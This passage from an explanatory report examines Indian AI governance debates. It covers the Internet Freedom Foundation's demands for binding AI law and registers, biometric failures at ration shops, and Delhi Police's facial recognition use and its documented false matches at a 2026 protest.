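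For gig workers, whose pay and tasks often depend on an app's algorithm, IFF asked for "a law or clear regulatory guidelines". This position is more flexible than its general argument against guidelines.

### Registers and the weakened RTI Act

A public register would also make up for some of the power people have lost under the Right to Information Act, 2005 (RTI Act). Section 8(1)(j) used to let officials withhold personal information if it had no connection with public activity or if disclosure would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. Even then, they had to release it when the larger public interest justified disclosure. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 replaced this with a plain exemption for personal information, effective November 2025. IFF had warned in its summary in March that the change could keep people from learning how AI systems work.

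Officials could use section 8(1)(j) of the RTI Act to withhold the names of people whom a system wrongly removed from a benefits list, which a journalist might need to check the official error rate. They could not properly use it to hide the error rate itself, which is not personal information. Section 8(2) still allows disclosure where the public interest outweighs the harm, but the person asking now depends on this general override instead of limits built into the exemption. Officials are more likely to withhold the software itself by citing the supplier's trade secrets, which fall under a separate exemption. A register would help because departments would have to publish the basic facts before anyone asked.

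### A refused ration

IFF wrote that biometric mismatches can already exclude people from food rations. For example, a farm labourer whose fingertips have worn smooth might go to the ration shop for her family's 20 kilograms of rice and fail the fingerprint scan three times. Even if the dealer knows her, he might send her away because the machine will not record the sale.

She has more remedies than IFF's analysis suggests. The National Food Security Act, 2013 entitles her household to the grain, and to a food security allowance if the government fails to supply it. She can complain to a District Grievance Redressal Officer and appeal to the State Food Commission, which can fine an official up to 5,000 rupees for ignoring the redressal officer's recommendation without good reason. She can also petition the High Court. In October 2017 the central food department instructed states not to turn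 people away because a biometric check had failed, so the dealer should have checked her identity another way and given her the rice.

All of this depends on her knowing the rules and having time to pursue a complaint while her family needs food. The 2017 instruction is also a ministry letter, the kind of instrument IFF distrusts. A statutory right to a human alternative would let a court enforce the same rule directly, and it would probably help her more than anything else on IFF's list. She could insist on getting the rice that day, if the law also gave the dealer a way to record the sale without the scanner.

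The other proposals would work more slowly. An impact assessment done before the scanners were installed should have found that manual workers fail fingerprint checks more often. Her lawyer could use a register to find out who supplied the system, and a published audit to find out how many others it had rejected. A tribunal with the right powers could order the department to repair the system for everyone, whereas the grievance officer deals mainly with her complaint. But a tribunal in the state capital might be no easier for her to reach than the High Court.

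The case also suggests that legislation has limits. The Food Security Act is binding and people still go without rations, so IFF's statute would need money and staff to enforce it. It would also need a definition of AI broad enough to include fingerprint matching. The committee's definition arguably does, since it covers systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as decisions. A narrower law written for chatbots would not cover the labourer's case.

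### The case for waiting

Supporters of the 2025 Guidelines answer that companies are not free to do as they like. The committee listed existing laws that could apply to particular AI harms, including the IT Act for deepfakes, consumer law for misleading claims about AI products and the data protection law for training on personal data without consent. In December 2025 the government added that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" and that sectoral regulators would handle enforcement (Press Information Bureau, 2025). A non-binding document cannot disallow anything, so this reply depends on the regulators.

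That works reasonably well for banks, which the Reserve Bank can inspect and punish, but badly for police forces and welfare departments, which have no comparable regulator. The committee's list of harms does not mention public authorities wrongly refusing benefits. Its entry on biased hiring software cites laws on disability, transgender people, wages and atrocities against Dalits and Adivasis, but India has no general statute against caste discrimination by private employers. An employer who did not know that its software was rejecting Dalit surnames would probably commit no offence under the atrocities law. IFF rightly argued that existing laws assume a human decision-maker. Its argument is weaker on deepfakes, because using one to cheat somebody is already a crime.

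A better argument for waiting is that early rules may fit badly. The committee noted that AI agents, which act with little supervision, may force governments to rethink their approach. It wanted a national database of AI incidents to show which harms actually occur in India, and expected voluntary measures to supply evidence for later rules. Matthan helped write this case, and a Mint column, apparently also by him, praised the "pro-innovation tilt" of Indian AI governance. The argument gets some support from the European Commission, which in November 2025 proposed postponing the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

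IFF's risk tiers address only part of this objection. They would spare simple chatbots, but Parliament would still have to decide which systems are high-risk, and IFF has borrowed its model from the law that Europe was struggling to apply. IFF's reply is much stronger for older technology. India has used fingerprint scanners in ration shops for years, and more voluntary reporting isn't needed to show that some fingerprints don't scan. The incident database is also weak because organisations would report without the threat of penalties, and a department has little reason to volunteer its own failures.

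Cost is another concern with binding rules. The committee wanted to avoid "burdensome regulations" while India's AI industry is young. The consulting firm EY approved, writing in its *AI governance guidelines* that the incident database and the focus on human accountability would improve safety without new compliance burdens. The concern is most serious for small firms, because an audit costs much the same whatever the client's size. If an audit cost two million rupees, a large bank could easily afford it, but a start-up selling software to clinics might have to dismiss an engineer. IFF's tiers would not help that start-up, since medical software would probably count as high-risk. Parliament could subsidise audits or let small firms share them, but IFF's summary proposes neither.

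Advice from industry weakens the cost objection somewhat. Krupesh Bhat, founder of the software company Melento, told Entrepreneur India for its article *India’s AI Guidelines Adopt A Softer Approach But With Scope And Limitations* that India's approach was smart and "light on law, heavy on learning". But Bhat also advised firms selling abroad to document what data they used, how they tested their models and where they checked for bias. Exporters who follow this advice will already have done much of the preparation for an audit. The cost argument is weakest against IFF's demands on the state, because a register of government algorithms costs a start-up almost nothing.

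### The promised AI law

The government has since moved closer to IFF on the need for legislation. On 19 December 2025 it told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. But on 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. According to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026), the paper would be the basis of a "techno-legal" framework, which builds legal requirements into the technology itself. *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), from the news agency IANS, reports Vaishnaw as saying that the paper would concentrate on safety, that legislation alone could not govern AI, and that industry would have to take the main responsibility for the risks.

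Vaishnaw went further on 23 October, saying that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold and now called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He did not explain what had changed since December. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that the paper would now come in the "coming weeks", but that no date was given. Vaishnaw named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as sectors adopting AI quickly, but set out no duties for them. He did not mention policing or welfare, the uses that worry IFF most. A law limited to business would meet IFF's demand for binding rules but leave out the uses that matter most to labourers who depend on rations.

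The one-month deadline passed on 8 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the consultation paper was late, amid global concerns about AI and encryption. New abilities in the most advanced models are a fair reason to rethink the rules for those models, but they do little to justify delaying a register of the systems that Indian departments already use.

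## Facial recognition and surveillance by the state

Police forces were using AI long before Vaishnaw said that its risks called for a law. IFF began campaigning against their facial recognition systems in 2019 and has since demanded a halt, a moratorium, a strict law and a complete ban. Its main argument, that the police have no legal authority to scan crowds, has hardly changed.

### How a face becomes an alert

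Facial recognition software finds the face in a camera image and turns it into a template, a string of numbers describing the face's features. The software compares this template with templates made from stored photographs and gives each pair a similarity score. When a score passes a threshold the operator has set, the system reports a match. An officer should then decide whether the two pictures show the same person.

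Verification compares one face with one record, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Identification searches for one face among everyone in a database. A verification error often denies a service to someone entitled to it, such as a labourer whose fingerprints fail to match at the ration shop. An identification error can send the police after the wrong person, and such errors become more likely as the database grows.

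Because wanted people are rare in most crowds, facial recognition software with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alerts. In a hypothetical scan of 100,000 faces at a rally, where 10 belong to wanted people and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, police would get about 100 false alerts. Even if the software caught all 10 wanted people, roughly ten alerts in eleven would be wrong. A higher match threshold would reduce the false alerts but miss more wanted people.

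In 2022 Delhi Police told IFF, in reply to an RTI request, that it treats a similarity score above 80% as a positive match. Matches at that score could be wrong once in a thousand times or once in three, depending on the software, the photographs and the database. The Economic Times misread the threshold as 80% accuracy, as Biometric Update's *Indian police using 80 percent facial recognition confidence threshold* pointed out. National Herald's *Delhi police's 80% match of facial recognition to catch accused* explained the difference but also included the mistaken claim that the threshold implies a 20% margin of error. Only testing would show the actual error rate, and Delhi Police does not appear to have published any test results.

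MediaNama (2020) reported that Delhi and Kolkata police refused in 2020 to give IFF details of their facial recognition systems. Telangana's technology agency told IFF that its software, meant to authenticate remote voters in Hyderabad's municipal elections, was 80% accurate and that the agency did not intend to improve it.

### The Puttaswamy test

IFF's legal argument rests on *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), in which the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. A government may interfere with privacy only if a law authorises it, the aim is legitimate, and the interference is proportionate, so the state should use the least intrusive method that works. Lawyers often add a fourth requirement, safeguards against abuse.

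IFF thinks Indian deployments of facial recognition are flawed from the outset because no statute authorises them. Marda (2020), in *View*, reports that when IFF challenged a proposed national facial recognition system, the Home Ministry cited a 2009 Cabinet note as the system's legal basis. A Cabinet note records a decision within the executive, and Parliament never votes on it.

Delhi Police now relies on an order it issued on 9 June 2022. The News Minute's *Explained* says the order covers "suspected individuals or known criminals", while BOOM's *Smile, You're At A Protest* (2026) lists missing children, unclaimed bodies and serious crime. Either way, the police gave themselves permission, much as MeitY did with its March 2024 advisory.

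The government can reply that police have a general duty to prevent crime and have always watched crowds. That may well justify an officer filming with a camcorder, but it is a weaker basis for turning every passing face into biometric data and checking it against a criminal database. In a similar case, *Bridges* (2020), England's Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, partly because the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The court did not require a new statute, so an Indian court could conceivably accept detailed published rules, which IFF would consider inadequate.

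IFF's case is weakest on legitimate aim, since finding a murder suspect is plainly one. It is stronger on proportionality, because the police scan thousands of people to find a few. On safeguards, replies to IFF's Right to Information requests showed that Delhi Police had done no privacy assessment before introducing facial recognition. In 2022, the government think tank NITI Aayog listed the lack of a grievance system among the technology's risks, according to a court petition published by LiveLaw (2026). The Digital Personal Data Protection Act does little to provide these safeguards, because it gives state agencies broad exemptions.

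### From missing children to a demand for a ban

Delhi Police acquired facial recognition software in March 2018 to identify missing children, after a father's petition in the Delhi High Court. In December 2019 it used the same software to screen the crowd at a Modi rally, comparing faces against a set of images that included people filmed at protests, according to Inc42's *IFF Sends Legal Notice To Govt For Surveillance Using Facial Recognition*. IFF sent a legal notice to the Home Ministry and the police commissioner demanding a complete halt. It argued that the High Court had given no clear direction to use facial recognition even to find children, let alone to screen crowds.

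The change of purpose also makes errors more serious. If software wrongly matches a child in a care home, a social worker checks the file and the search continues, but a wrong match in a riot investigation can put somebody in jail.

IFF's next demand followed the Delhi riots of February 2020. According to IFF's *IFF proposes a three year moratorium on the use of Facial Recognition* (2020), Home Minister Amit Shah told Parliament that police were using facial recognition to find rioters, and on 19 March IFF asked for a three-year moratorium and a public consultation. The government did not impose the moratorium.

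By November 2021 IFF was calling for a complete ban on the use of facial recognition by government bodies, the police and the security agencies. That same month, the Internet Freedom Foundation's *One year of #ProjectPanoptic* (2021) described a ban as the "ideal goal" and a strict law as the realistic one, because the government had already spent so much on the technology. IFF planned to draft a law that would limit use to certain situations and provide oversight. These positions are compatible as a negotiating strategy, but they leave it unclear whether IFF would accept, for example, a court-approved search for a kidnapped child.

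IFF's recent wording is narrower. In February 2026, IFF and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, published *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding*. The report recommended prohibiting predictive policing and the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance, according to Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India’s AI governance* (2026). It also warned of a feedback loop. If police have mostly arrested people from one neighbourhood, software trained on those records will send officers back there, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions. The report also called for independent oversight and risk assessments of AI systems that state authorities buy or use.

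### Counting the systems

IFF launched Project Panoptic, its tracker of facial recognition systems, on 27 November 2020, and volunteers helped build the website. In June 2026, the tracker's home page, *Facial Recognition Systems in India*, showed 170 systems, 118 RTI requests and spending of 15.13 billion rupees, all marked as estimates from available information.

The page labels the 170 systems "installed", but Biometric Update's *India has 170 facial recognition systems, but only a handful are operational* reported the same total in June 2024, when only 20 were operating and most of the others were still in tender or procurement. The total has not changed in two years, so it probably misses newer projects. It is also a poor measure of scale, because a single project can be very large. Eastern Railway announced 540 working facial recognition systems at 143 stations in 2025, according to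 The Reporters' Collective's *Banned in Europe, Scanning Faces in India*. A business partner of the software's Spanish supplier put the watchlist at around a million people.

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) studied camera coverage in Hyderabad with Amnesty International and Article 19, a free-expression group. Volunteers mapped visible outdoor cameras in two neighbourhoods, and the groups estimated that the cameras covered 53.7% of Kala Pathar and 62.7% of Kishan Bagh (*Project Panoptic has partnered with Amnesty International & Article 19*, 2021). These figures measure how hard it is to avoid a camera, but they don't show how many of the cameras fed facial recognition software.

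The groups also collected videos of Hyderabad police telling people to remove their masks and photographing them. Police photographed the activist S.Q. Masood this way in 2021, and he challenged the state's use of facial recognition in the Telangana High Court with IFF's support. In January 2022, the court asked the state to respond, but it appears not to have issued a judgment by early December 2026.

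IFF relies mainly on RTI requests for its research, but these don't work when a private company runs the system. Digi Yatra, a Civil Aviation Ministry initiative, lets passengers pass through airports using facial recognition. The Digi Yatra Foundation runs it, and the government treats that company as outside the RTI Act. The state-owned Airports Authority of India holds 26% of the foundation, and airport operators hold the rest. The Act covers bodies that the government owns, controls or substantially finances, so the government's position is plausible on shareholding alone. IFF's complaint is still fair, because passengers submit face scans to a scheme that a ministry promotes, but they cannot use the Act to get information from the company that runs it.

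### The police case, tested at Jantar Mantar

The police's most sympathetic evidence for facial recognition concerns missing children. Delhi Police reported that a trial in April 2018 identified 2,930 missing children in four days, among about 45,000 living in care homes. But IFF's Anushka Jain recalled to BloombergQuint that police had also told the High Court the system was only 1–2% accurate. The two figures are hard to reconcile without knowing how the police defined accuracy.

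Police say facial recognition software solves cases. An investigating officer told The Wire that facial recognition and image enhancement tools had identified all the accused in the killing of Ratan Lal, a policeman who died in the 2020 riots. A prosecutor told the Delhi High Court that the enhancement software was enough to establish identity, according to the investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. Some of the suspects have spent years in jail without a trial, so courts have yet to test much of this evidence.

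Crowd safety is a good reason for some cameras. SFLC.in's *Artificial Intelligence and Surveillance in India* recorded that police used AI at the 2025 Ganpati processions to estimate crowd sizes and watch the immersion spots. But software can count a crowd and warn of a crush without identifying anyone.

The Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), a satirical youth movement, held a sit-in at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's main protest site, over alleged irregularities in a medical entrance exam. After clashes on 20 July 2026, police put four facial recognition units at the entrances and exits. *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (Mehrotra, 2026) cites a police source who said the aim was to stop people with criminal backgrounds from exploiting the protest. Other sources said the system did not use records from Aadhaar, the national identity scheme.

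IFF wrote to the police commissioner and filed RTI requests. It wanted the police to stop live facial recognition, erase protesters' biometric data and publish the rules governing its use, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2026). A researcher in Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *The Surveillance State Comes to India’s Gen Z Protests* (2026) asked whether police were also searching wider population databases, since a journalist's video appeared to show protesters' names on a screen. She acknowledged that the short clip was not conclusive. Suspicion is understandable, because Shah told Parliament in 2020 that police had used voter and driving licence data to identify rioters.

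In August, Delhi Police told the Supreme Court that the system had matched 2,873 people with police records between 20 and 26 July. The police said officers would verify each person's identity and presence before acting, and that the system kept no profiles of peaceful protesters without records, according to Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’* (2026). Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest* noted that a match did not mean the person had committed an offence at the protest.

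At least 25 of the people matched could not have been there because they were in prison at the time. A newspaper found this by checking 205 of those matched against police, jail and court records, according to Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a summary on an exam-preparation site. The OECD's *Delhi Police Facial Recognition System Misidentifies Jailed Individuals at Protest* (2026) also records the 25 errors. That is 12% of the sample, but it isn't the system's overall error rate. The people sampled were accused of murder, attempted murder or rape, so they were more likely than most to be in jail. But the check would also have missed anyone wrongly matched who was not in prison.

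Field verification should catch such errors, and the police are right that a match alone proves little. But they have not published a standard for verification, and the person matched may never find out. Civilsdaily also reported that 1,884 of the 2,873 fell outside the serious offences named in the police's breakdown. That seems to conflict with the police's assurance that the records cover only people accused of serious crimes.

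### Two petitions on one day

On 13 August 2026 the Supreme Court declined a plea by the advocate Narendra Kumar Goswami that resembled much of IFF's programme. Goswami wanted the government to disclose its high-risk AI systems, audit them for bias and publish impact assessments. He also sought binding guidelines and steps towards a law on the state's use of AI. Chief Justice Surya Kant's bench called the issue highly technical and a matter of policy. "We are not the experts," it said, according to The Pioneer's *Supreme Court asks Govt to consider AI ethics guidelines* (2026). It told Goswami to send his petition to the government as a representation (a formal request) to supplement one he had made in February. The court asked the authorities to consider his suggestions and expressed no opinion on the merits.

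The same bench agreed that day to hear A.A. Rahim's challenge to facial recognition at Jantar Mantar. Rahim, a Communist member of Parliament's upper house, relies on *Puttaswamy* and wants the court to stop indiscriminate biometric surveillance of peaceful assemblies until Parliament authorises and regulates it, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026). He also wants people to be able to see their data and seek its deletion. Courts routinely decide questions like Rahim's, which is whether one police force broke the Constitution, whereas Goswami had asked the judges to set policy for every ministry. IFF's privacy argument therefore has a better chance in court than its demand for a general AI law.

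The court does not appear to have ruled on Rahim's petition by early December. In October, McConvey (2026) reported in *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* that Delhi Police was planning AI-equipped riot vans and a network of facial recognition cameras. The longer the court takes, the more equipment the police will have bought, and in 2021 IFF cited such spending as the reason a ban was unlikely.
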